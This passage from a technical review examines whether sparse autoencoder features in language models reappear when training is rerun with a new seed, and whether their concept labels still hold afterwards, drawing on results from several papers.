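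Song and colleagues' choice of settings also explains little of the reversal. For each SAE type, they tried a range of sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so ReLU SAEs had the same chance as the others to do well on that metric, within the range tried. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU and TopK settings were both at the sparsest end of the range, so either type might have scored higher with a sparser setting. On Gemma-2-2B, both best settings fell inside the range, and TopK still scored much higher. Because the reported settings may differ in sparsity and reconstruction quality, the scores don't show which SAE type is more reproducible when those are equal.

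Features that activate rarely or never are a more promising explanation. A dead feature, one that never activates, learns nothing from the data, so its vector should match a vector from another run only about as well as chance. Song and colleagues found more rarely active or dead features in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, and the cosine similarities of their ReLU pairs had a peak at zero. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active features miss. Only 0.3% of their ReLU features were unstable at the sparser setting, so very few could have been dead.

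For dead features alone to explain the ReLU average of 0.47 on Pythia-160M, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead. This estimate assumes that the active ReLU features matched as well as the TopK features, with an average of 0.82, and that the dead ones had a cosine of 0.16, about the value expected for random vectors. Song and colleagues report a larger proportion of dead and rarely active features in the ReLU SAEs, but they don't say that half of the dictionary is dead. Dead features are therefore probably part of the reason for the low average, but perhaps not all of it.

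The choice of language model may matter as well. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In their results, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M, barely above ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, the second-highest score there. The width and the number of runs also differed between the two models, so those differences could also explain the change.

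The evidence supports the claim that, on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with few dead features reproduce better than TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. We can't say which type reproduces better in general until someone trains both on the same models, matches them for sparsity and reconstruction, and scores the active features separately.

### Common features return more often

Within a single SAE, how often a feature activates gives some indication of whether it will reappear after retraining. Song and colleagues matched the features of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by activation frequency.

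| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.514 | 0.280 | 127 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.742 | 0.295 | 2,542 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.837 | 0.209 | 10,013 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.888 | 0.157 | 3,548 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.964 | 0.087 | 33 |

The mean score rises steadily from the rarest features to the most common, so rare features are less reproducible on average. But the two extreme groups contain only 160 of about 16,000 pairs, and more than half of the total shortfall from a perfect score between these two runs comes from the large middle group, whose features activate between about 50 and 1,200 times per million tokens. The standard deviations are also large, so a feature's frequency is a poor predictor of whether it will return.

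Song and colleagues' measure of frequency could exaggerate the trend somewhat. When they analyze individual pairs, they use the lower of the two activation frequencies. If their method matches a common feature with an unrelated rare one, the pair counts as rare and adds a low cosine similarity to the rare end of the scale.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency on GPT-2 without relying on pairs. Unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable features on 0.44%. Even the unstable features were not especially rare by the standard of the table above, since 0.18% is 1,800 activations per million tokens, though a few very active features could raise the average. In the embedding models studied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the small-SAE features that had matches in all the larger SAEs also tended to be the more common ones.

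Paulo and Belrose found an exception to this pattern. They counted each feature's activations over 10 million tokens and compared that count with how many of eight other runs contained a counterpart. As expected, the most active features had counterparts in all eight runs and the least active had none. In between, many features without counterparts activated more often than features that returned every time. Frequency even tended to fall as the average cosine rose. A researcher who kept only the frequent features of such an SAE would therefore keep many that don't return and discard some that do.

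In the GPT-2 SAEs, many unstable features activated on punctuation or fragments of words, such as "cran" in "cranberries", while stable features more often activated on a whole word, a group of synonyms or a phrase such as "no longer". Stable features were also much more likely to have a close match in the SAE of the next layer.

### What unstable features contribute

A feature that rarely returns could still be important to the reconstruction in its own run. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen groups of features in a trained SAE. They measured how much the reconstruction's explained variance fell, and how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token when the damaged reconstruction replaced its original activations.

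Unstable features activate less often than stable ones, so removing equal numbers of each would make the loss of unstable features look less harmful. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four unstable features for every stable one and repeated each draw ten times. Going by the average frequencies, the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Removing the unstable group still changed the explained variance only slightly and worsened the predictions only modestly, while removing the stable group did considerably more damage on both measures.

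Switching off features also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could itself disturb the model. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues ran a second version in which they rescaled each damaged reconstruction to its original length. The two groups of features were active about equally often, but stable features more often had very large activations. Some of the extra damage from removing stable features may therefore reflect the size of their activations.

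The main GPT-2 dictionary has about 1,600 unstable features and 8,600 stable ones. A comparison with four unstable features for every stable one can therefore include all the unstable features but only about 400 stable ones, fewer than 5% of that group. The seed thus has much less effect on what a TopK SAE reconstructs than on which features it contains, at least in this setting.

That is reassuring for a researcher who needs a good overall reconstruction, but less so for one who wants to interpret a particular feature. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, where a specialised feature is rarely active. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations that they could not match in a second run. Leaving it out would hardly change the average loss on web pages, even if the model relied on it for every such citation.

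## Why do two training runs find different features?

Two runs that differ only in their seed minimise the same loss on the same data, so the differences between their features must come from their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the loss being non-convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and small downhill steps from any starting point lead to its lowest value. A non-convex loss can have many separate low points, called local optima, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

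The toy SAE shows that the loss is not convex. The original toy SAE and a copy in which the French and food features have swapped positions both exactly reconstruct the activation vector $(0,0,6)$, which represents a French word unrelated to food. If the loss were convex, an SAE with weights halfway between theirs would also reconstruct it exactly. But averaging the weights turns both features into $(0.3,0.4,0.5)$, and the reconstruction becomes $(1.8,2.4,3)$, with a squared error of 18.

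Two optima that contain the same features in a different order are harmless. Retraining is a problem only if other optima have different features and a similar loss. Non-convexity allows such optima but does not guarantee them, and it does not determine how many features two optima share. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected more overlap than they found.

An SAE's reconstruction error is convex in the decoder when the codes are fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder and the set of active features are fixed. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this structure piecewise biconvex and links it to spurious minima, which are local minima that are not the best solution.

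TopK adds a discontinuity. Suppose two features have values of 4.01 and 3.99 on some token and only one more feature can be active. A tiny change in the weights can switch which one is active, making the reconstruction jump. Only the active feature learns from that token through the reconstruction error, so a small difference in the initial weights could decide which feature comes to represent a concept. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the discontinuity may explain why their TopK SAEs were less reproducible than their ReLU SAEs, but they did not test this separately.

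On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer unstable features in JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs. JumpReLU features are discontinuous too, jumping from zero to their threshold, so discontinuity can't be the whole explanation. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had almost the same share of unstable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues suspect the fixed limit on the number of active features, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch.

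### When should the solution be unique?

A dictionary is identifiable if sparse data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) derived conditions under which any algorithm that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse codes must recover the original dictionary. Song and colleagues apply one of Hillar and Sommer's theorems to SAEs.

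The theorem relies on the spark condition. A dictionary $A$ satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same vector:

$$Af=Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f=f' \qquad\text{whenever } \|f\|_0\le k \text{ and } \|f'\|_0\le k,$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $f$. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors, meaning a set in which one vector is a weighted sum of the others. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$.

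The toy dictionary fails the spark condition at $k=2$, which requires a spark greater than 4. Its food vector is $d_4=0.6\,d_1+0.8\,d_2$, so $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_4$ are linearly dependent and the spark is 3. The vector $(3,4,0)$ therefore has two codes that are sparse enough, $5d_4$ and $3d_1+4d_2$. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so a dictionary with more than $d$ vectors can satisfy the condition only if $2k\le d$. This limit alone does not rule out satisfying the condition on GPT-2, where $k=64$ and $d=768$.

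According to the theorem, there is a set of

$$n=k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse codes, called a witness set, that settles the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries of width $F$ both satisfy the spark condition, and both exactly reproduce the vectors that these codes generate, using at most $k$ features for each. Then the dictionaries can differ only in the order and scale of their vectors.

Song and colleagues list three conditions that together would make a TopK SAE identifiable:

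1. Every code has at most $k$ active features, which TopK ensures.
2. The reconstruction error is close to zero on data that contain a witness set.
3. Decoding any sparse code and encoding the result returns approximately the same code.

In its exact form, the third condition implies the spark condition. If two codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them, so it would fail to recover the other. The toy SAE fails the third condition with the code $(0,0,0,5)$, which decodes to $(3,4,0)$. The inner products of this vector with the four encoder vectors are 3, 4, 0 and 5, and keeping the largest two gives $(0,4,0,5)$.

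The conditions for this guarantee are very hard to meet. With 16 features and $k=3$, there are 560 possible sets of active features, and a witness set has $3\times560^2=940{,}800$ codes. For the main GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 features and $k=64$, the same formula gives about $10^{363}$ codes, but they trained on $10^9$ tokens. Their SAEs also leave about 11% of the variance unexplained, so the second condition fails even on the data they have. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the witness set from real activations, and treat agreement between runs as empirical evidence of consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

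These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues' synthetic test, with 16 true features and $k=3$, used only 50,000 data points, about 5% of the size of the witness set. The TopK SAEs still reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true dictionary, while the L1 SAEs peaked at 0.72 during training and ended at 0.63. The TopK SAEs had the advantage of the correct width and $k$, which nobody knows for a language model.

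*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a related result for dictionaries of the wrong width. It assumes that activations are sums of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, in sufficiently varied combinations. Any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too narrow and only approximate the activations. If such an SAE has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers the most common directions first, and a wider SAE recovers more of them.

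The paper illustrates this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. In a very small vocabulary, a single word for "sidewalk with tree" would save space. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one meaning "without the sidewalk", so a somewhat larger vocabulary does better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

If this theory is right, runs with different seeds should both find the common features, as long as both get close enough to the best loss. The paper's experiments tested the theory's predictions by varying the width and the training data, not the seed alone. Among SAEs trained on five different text collections, each pair shared between 26% and 59% of its features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15%. This supports the idea of a common core of features,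 but it doesn't explain why runs on identical data still differ in the rest.

### Too many features or too few

Two training runs may find different features because the SAE's width doesn't match the number of concepts. In a synthetic test with 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the SAEs resembled the true dictionary (0.95) more than each other (0.77). Song and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this to selection ambiguity, in which different runs settle on different near-copies of the same true feature.

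However, part of that gap comes from the scoring. The comparison with the true dictionary counts only the best 80 of the SAE's 160 features, because there are only 80 true features to pair them with. The comparison between runs counts all 160, including any that represent nothing well. The gap therefore overstates how much of the disagreement comes from choosing between good copies.

When the SAE had only 80 features, it could not represent all 800 true ones. Similarity with the true dictionary fell to 0.75, and similarity between runs fell to 0.60. Even these values overstate how much the SAE recovered. Song and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with 20-dimensional activations and got 0.74 and 0.62. A random direction in 20 dimensions has a best absolute cosine of about 0.67 with 800 others, so the SAE had recovered little more than chance would give.

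Choosing the wrong $k$ has similar effects. In another synthetic experiment, each data point combined eight true features, and recovery was best when the SAE also used $k=8$. Recovery fell sharply with a smaller $k$, which forced the SAE to merge or ignore true features, and more slowly with a larger $k$, which allowed near-duplicates. These activations had only eight dimensions, too few for the spark condition to hold with eight active features, so the experiment doesn't show how large either effect would be where a unique solution exists.

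In real text, the same SAE can be too wide for some concepts and too narrow for others. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word appears about 1/n as often as the most common. Song and colleagues imitated this by sorting 800 true features into ten groups of 80 with Zipf-distributed frequencies, then training SAEs with 80 features. The number of SAE features matched to a group grew roughly with the group's probability raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 SAE features, and the rarest, which appears a tenth as often, gets fewer than two.

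In that experiment, even the most common group had too few SAE features. A larger simulation had 400,000 true features in 50,000 groups of eight, so a common group could receive more SAE features than it needed. With only 80 or 160 SAE features, frequency was only weakly related to how well features matched across runs. The relationship was clear with 1,000 SAE features and strong with 10,000.

This account fits the tendency of common features to reappear more often across runs, but it does not explain why Paulo and Belrose found many frequent features with no counterpart in any other run. It is also hard to refute, because no one knows how many concepts a language model represents, and features can differ between runs whether the autoencoder is too wide or too narrow.

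Near-copies of features are probably not a main reason that training runs on GPT-2 find different features. If runs often had different numbers of copies of a concept, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching would give different results, but Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no difference.

### Different vectors for the same subspace

Two runs can also represent the same region of activation space with different vectors. Suppose that some of a model's activity lies in a plane. Run A learns three decoder vectors at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°:

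$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

$$b_1=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad b_2=(-1,0),\quad b_3=\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every point of the plane is a sum of at most two vectors from either run, with no negative coefficients. The unit vector at 30°, for example, is

$$(0.866,\,0.5)=1.155\,a_1+0.577\,a_2=1.155\,b_1+0.577\,b_3.$$

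Both codes use two features with the same total activation. Yet each vector of run A has cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 with those of run B, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. A researcher would conclude that all three features had disappeared, although the new run represents the same plane equally well. PW-MCC, by contrast, ignores the sign of the cosine, so it would pair each vector with its exact opposite and return a perfect score of 1.

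The spark condition rules this case out when $k=2$, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of vectors has an advantage. If they all lie at 0°, 120° and 240°, run A needs one feature for each, while run B needs two, since $a_1=b_1+b_3$. An L1 penalty would then be twice as large for run B. A TopK SAE that can use two features for each point would reconstruct the points perfectly with either set, so its loss would be the same for both. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and why a larger $k$ made features less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that the seed has less influence on the features when sparsity is stricter.

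To look for such subspaces in real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the decoder vectors of unstable features occupy. They used the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the set of vectors extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. If the vectors extend equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $r$. For equally large sets of features on GPT-2, it was 65% of the full dimension for unstable features and 81% for stable ones. Out of 768 dimensions, that is about 498 and 621.

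They then tested whether the region is the same across seeds. The main directions of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of the variation among another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on a run with a different seed. Unstable features thus lie in a similar region in each run, even though the individual vectors change.

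This is weaker evidence than the plane example might suggest. The unstable features span about 500 effective dimensions, which is most of the space, so they are not confined to a small subspace where a new run would have only a few alternatives. That region could still contain many small subspaces, but measuring all the unstable features together can't reveal them.

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to test how consistently SAEs recover features that share a small subspace. They built a dictionary of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and the other 20 lying in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. As a group, however, the vectors learned for the plane were more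 similar across runs than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane probably does not explain all of that low rate. With four evenly spaced vectors, every direction in a plane is within 45° of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.71. If each run had covered the plane with 20 evenly spread vectors, nearly every one would have had a match. The learned vectors must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or left much of it uncovered. Covering every direction takes many more vectors in a subspace with more dimensions, so rotation alone can more easily prevent matches there.

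Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover the directions of the 20 true features from the data. They selected activations on which only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction except for that feature's contribution, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the learned vectors had been. This suggests that an unstable feature can be a poor estimate of a real concept, rather than one of several equally correct ways to describe it. However, the method requires knowing the number of true features in advance, and putting the recovered vectors back into the SAE did not improve its explained variance.

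Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one way instability can arise. They state that their results don't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may have no single direction for an SAE to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, years, colours and days of the week. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each of these concepts lay along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. Moving an activation along the manifold, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, gradually changed the model's output, so the manifold's shape affects what the model does.

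Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and their activations vary as the input moves along it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and few are active together. In dilution, many features with overlapping ranges cover the manifold redundantly. They classify both shattering and dilution as tiling.

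In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features per data point. They shattered the manifolds when fewer features were active and diluted them when many more were. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE with 64 to 256 active features per token and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that activated on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

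Features can tile a manifold in many equally good ways. One run might have a feature that peaks at 1985, while another has two that peak at 1980 and 1990. The vectors may not match, and labels such as "the mid-1980s" and "around 1990" would seem to describe different discoveries. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could account for instability across runs, although their experiments compare types of SAE and sparsity settings, not seeds. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar possibility, that different seeds lead to different linear approximations of a nonlinear representation.

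The explanation should apply more to some concepts than to others. There are only seven days of the week, and the SAEs had features selective for each day, so new runs would probably place their features at the same seven points. Temperature has no natural divisions like these, so different runs could place their features at different points. Comparing how often features reappear for these two kinds of concept would test the explanation.

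If this account is right, comparing decoder vectors one at a time is the wrong way to find what survived retraining. Bhalla and colleagues tried to sort nine features into the three manifolds they represented. Cosines between the decoder vectors failed to separate the groups, but measures of which features tend to activate together or separately succeeded. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes instead that activations are made up of fixed directions. Each view could be right for different concepts in the same model.

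### Splitting and absorption

Concepts also form hierarchies, and runs may divide them up differently. In feature splitting, several specific features of a larger SAE replace one general feature of a smaller one. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may fail to activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word is active. If another run has no feature for "lion", its L feature may activate on that word, and the two runs' L features would then differ in their activations and possibly in their vectors.

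Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. They cite a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, in which absorption increased with fewer active features, longer training and wider SAEs. If absorption were the main cause, all three changes should make runs agree less. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider SAEs did make runs agree less, but fewer active features and longer training made them agree more.

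Paulo and Belrose also found no sign of absorption in the SAEs they trained on MLP outputs. This is weaker evidence, because researchers had mostly used the existing measure of absorption on the residual stream, and Paulo and Belrose note that it may miss absorption elsewhere. Their argument from the three trends doesn't rule out absorption as a smaller contributor either, since a stronger effect could mask it.

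Splitting may be temporary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that a general feature that disappears as SAEs get wider should return once they are wide enough to represent both it and the specific ones. The paper tested this on three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and biological species). Recovery at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features, and in some cases a general feature faded at intermediate widths and then returned. These SAEs used embeddings of whole texts, so the result may not apply to the layers of a language model. If it does, two runs at an intermediate width could disagree about general features that both would recover at a larger width.

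### Is a lost feature's information still in the new run?

Non-convexity makes no prediction about this, since a different optimum may or may not represent the same concept. The more specific accounts do:

| Cause of the mismatch | Where the old feature's information should be |
|---|---|
| More features than concepts | In another copy with a similar vector |
| Fewer features than concepts | Merged into a feature for several concepts, or missing |
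| Different vectors for one subspace | Spread over several features in that subspace |
| Different tiling of a manifold | In features that cover overlapping ranges of values |
| Splitting | In several narrower features, or in one broader one |
| Absorption | Divided between a general feature and specific ones |

Of these explanations, only a shortage of features implies that the new run may have lost the old feature's information altogether. A useful test is whether a few of the new run's features can be combined to give the old decoder vector, and whether they activate on the same tokens as the old feature. Without a limit on the number of features, the test would be too easy to pass, because a dictionary of 16,384 vectors will normally span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activation space, so some weighted sum of them gives any vector.

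Removing unstable features barely changes explained variance, so explained variance can't show whether their information survives retraining either. The subspace results of Gerasimov and colleagues make it likely that much of the information survives in some form, but they describe unstable features as a group. To check a single feature, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations, a researcher would have to search the new run for a group of features that together respond to the same citations.

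## Does a concept label still hold after retraining?

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "country names in Supreme Court citations" and then retrains the SAE with a new seed. Matching decoder vectors between the two runs isn't enough to establish whether the label fits any feature in the new one. The label may fit a feature with a different vector, and a language model may describe a feature with a nearly identical vector in different words.

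### How a label can fail

The new run may have no feature for the concept. The citation feature looks like an example, since the partner that Paulo and Belrose found for it had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A random vector would usually have a closer neighbour, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

The new run may also have a counterpart that covers more or less than the label describes. In the "lion" example of feature absorption, the label "words that start with L" fits the L feature better in a run that has no separate "lion" feature. If the new run has separate features for many common L words, the label is too broad for that run's L feature.

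Sometimes the new run spreads the concept over several features. For example, some of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied represented years by their last digit and decade. If the new SAE does this, no single feature should be labeled "1985", although several features together identify that year.

Li tested whether groups of features could replace missing ones in SAEs for image models. For each feature, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the features in another run and compared the effects of ablating the two. The three settings had between 544 and 2,048 pairs whose vectors matched poorly, and the weighted sum reproduced the original effect for at most 11 of these pairs in any setting. Reproducing an effect is a stricter test than fitting a short description, so a label might hold more often than this.

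The label can also change when the feature hardly does. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a feature that a language model labelled as the dollar sign. On one text with three prices, the feature activated at 4.9 on the dollar sign, but also at 5.5 on the pound sign and 3.7 on the euro sign. Shown other excerpts, the language model might have written "currency symbols". If a close counterpart in a new run received that label, the concept would seem broader even though only the description had changed. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the more general point that scores based on written explanations depend on the quality of the explanation as well as on the feature.

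### Good labels on features that don't return

Paulo and Belrose generated labels for every feature in two of their runs on Pythia-160M and computed detection scores for them. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, and half of the labels scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Labels scored higher on average for features with counterparts in more of the other runs, but many features found in only one run also had labels with high scores.

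They illustrate this with five matched pairs, whose labels are shortened here:

| Cosine | Label in run 1 | Score | Label in run 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.865 | Characters inside a longer word, often not English | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal language | 0.91 | Punctuation or short words between clauses | 0.46 |
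| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.95 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency | 0.94 | Adverbs of frequency | 0.99 |

The contrast is sharp partly because of how Paulo and Belrose chose the pairs. Among pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.7, they looked for the best label in run 1 and the worst in run 2. Among pairs above 0.7, they looked for good labels in both runs. The table therefore shows that a feature with a good label can lack a counterpart, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

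The labels for the poorly matched partners score between 0.46 and 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. We therefore don't know what those features respond to, or whether they stand for different concepts.

The comparison covers only each feature's assigned partner, so another feature of run 2 might still fit the old label. Run 1 has at least two features for abbreviations in legal citations, with overlapping labels. Run 2 could have one broader feature for both, or divide the citations in some other way. In a more direct test, a language model would pick out texts that fit the old label, and the researcher would look for any feature in run 2 that activates on those texts and few others.

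Even so, the high detection scores among features found in only one run show that a good label is weak evidence that a feature will reappear after retraining. A detection score comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure whether another run would learn the feature.

### Do similar vectors get similar labels?

Song and colleagues compared labels across a wider range of cosines. They matched the features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, sorted the pairs by cosine, and generated a label for each feature. A language model then rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Each rating below is an average over 20 sampled pairs.

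| Label similarity | Cosine between the vectors | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.28 | 0.58 or more | 83% |
| 4.12 | 0.34 to 0.58 | 9% |
| 3.27 | 0.20 to 0.34 | 6% |
| 2.19 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 2% |
| 1.71 | 0.07 to 0.11 | under 1% |

Labels become more alike as the vectors do, so matching vectors is a reasonable first check on whether a label has survived. However, the top group contains 83% of all pairs and includes vectors with a cosine similarity as low as 0.58, about 54 degrees apart. Its average could combine nearly identical labels for the closest vectors with much weaker agreement at similarities around 0.6 or 0.7. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 falls inside this group, so the table doesn't show how well labels agree at that threshold.

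Twenty pairs is also a small sample for a group of 13,640. If one pair scored 1 instead of 9, the average would fall by 0.4. We don't know how similar two labels would be if the language model described the same feature twice, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 8.28 and 10 comes from differences between the features.

Li tried to compare feature names across runs without using written descriptions. Li used photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Li named a feature after an object category if that category covered at least half of the feature's activation. The name also had to hold on a second set of images. More than 90% of features got no name in any of the three settings, so Li could not make the planned comparison.

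Both features had names in only a few pairs. Among these, the names agreed in all 201 pairs where ablating each feature had nearly the same effect, and in 29 of the 30 where the effects differed. These pairs are not a representative sample, because only features closely tied to a whole object got names, and the same feature can appear in several pairs. Still, two features can share a name and affect the model differently, so finding the old label in a new run is not enough to carry over a claim about what the feature does.

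### What the labels of unstable features describe

Gerasimov and colleagues examined the wording of feature labels for one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The language model Qwen3-32B both wrote and scored the labels. The researchers kept labels with a detection score above 0.7 and counted how often certain words appeared in them. The columns below group the features by reappearance rate.

| Word in the label | Below 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
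|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of features | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Labels for unstable features more often describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those for stable features more often describe phrases or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns. The difference narrows quickly as stability increases. Features that reappear in just 5–10% of runs already have "phrase" in their labels five times as often as features that reappear in fewer runs.

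Some of the spelling labels may come from the labelling method. One label describes words that start with "wa", "por", "po" or similar combinations, which sounds more like a summary of the excerpts than a concept. A language model that finds no common meaning in the excerpts may describe the letters they share instead. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found many unstable features tied to punctuation and word fragments by looking directly at activations, so labelling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

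The 0.7 cut-off probably removes few poor labels. According to the paper, each score is the accuracy on 14 texts, only two of which are random. If the other 12 all activate the feature, a model that always answers "yes" scores at least 0.86. Passing the cut-off, as 1,020 unstable features did, is therefore weaker evidence of a good label than a high score in Paulo and Belrose's balanced test. However, perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

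Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones by their labels alone. They showed it the labels of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, marked only as 0 or 1, and asked it to classify 100 new ones. It classified 88% correctly, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The test set had equal numbers of stable and unstable features, but the dictionary has about 8,600 stable features and 1,600 unstable ones. If GPT-5 made errors equally often in both groups, it would correctly flag about 1,400 unstable features and wrongly flag about 1,000 stable ones, so about four in ten flagged features would be stable. The test also left out all features with intermediate reappearance rates, which are probably harder to classify. A label about spelling is therefore a reason to check a feature in another run, but not enough to dismiss it.

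A label that describes a meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will survive retraining either. The legal features from Pythia have specific, meaningful labels, but their assigned partners in the second run were poor matches.

### Good labels on an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features get good labels only when the language model has been trained. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), while others had random embeddings too.

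Heap and colleagues generated labels for 100 features from each SAE and measured how well a language model could use each label to recognise the tokens that activate the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same word had no consistent representation. Label scores then fell close to chance.

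The control suggests why the random models did so well. A random network can still give the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. The label "the word 'bank'" could be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about banks. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, where more abstract concepts are expected. Heap and colleagues also note that a random network may preserve real structure from its input, which the SAE's features and labels would then describe correctly.

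Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply in a random GPT-2, but SAEs trained on that model could still get high detection scores. Measuring stability therefore showed a difference between trained and random models that label scores could miss. This comparison covers only one small model, so we don't know whether stability would separate trained and random versions as clearly in larger models, where Heap and colleagues found that label scores overlapped.

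### What a label from one run supports

A feature's label is a claim about one SAE, and retraining with a new seed doesn't change that SAE. Its encoder still picks out the same texts from the same model, so an accurate label remains accurate even if no other run finds the feature. That is enough for someone who uses a single fixed SAE, for example to flag documents that contain legal citations. Song and colleagues want researchers to prioritize consistency, but they also accept that inconsistent features can be useful for exploration.

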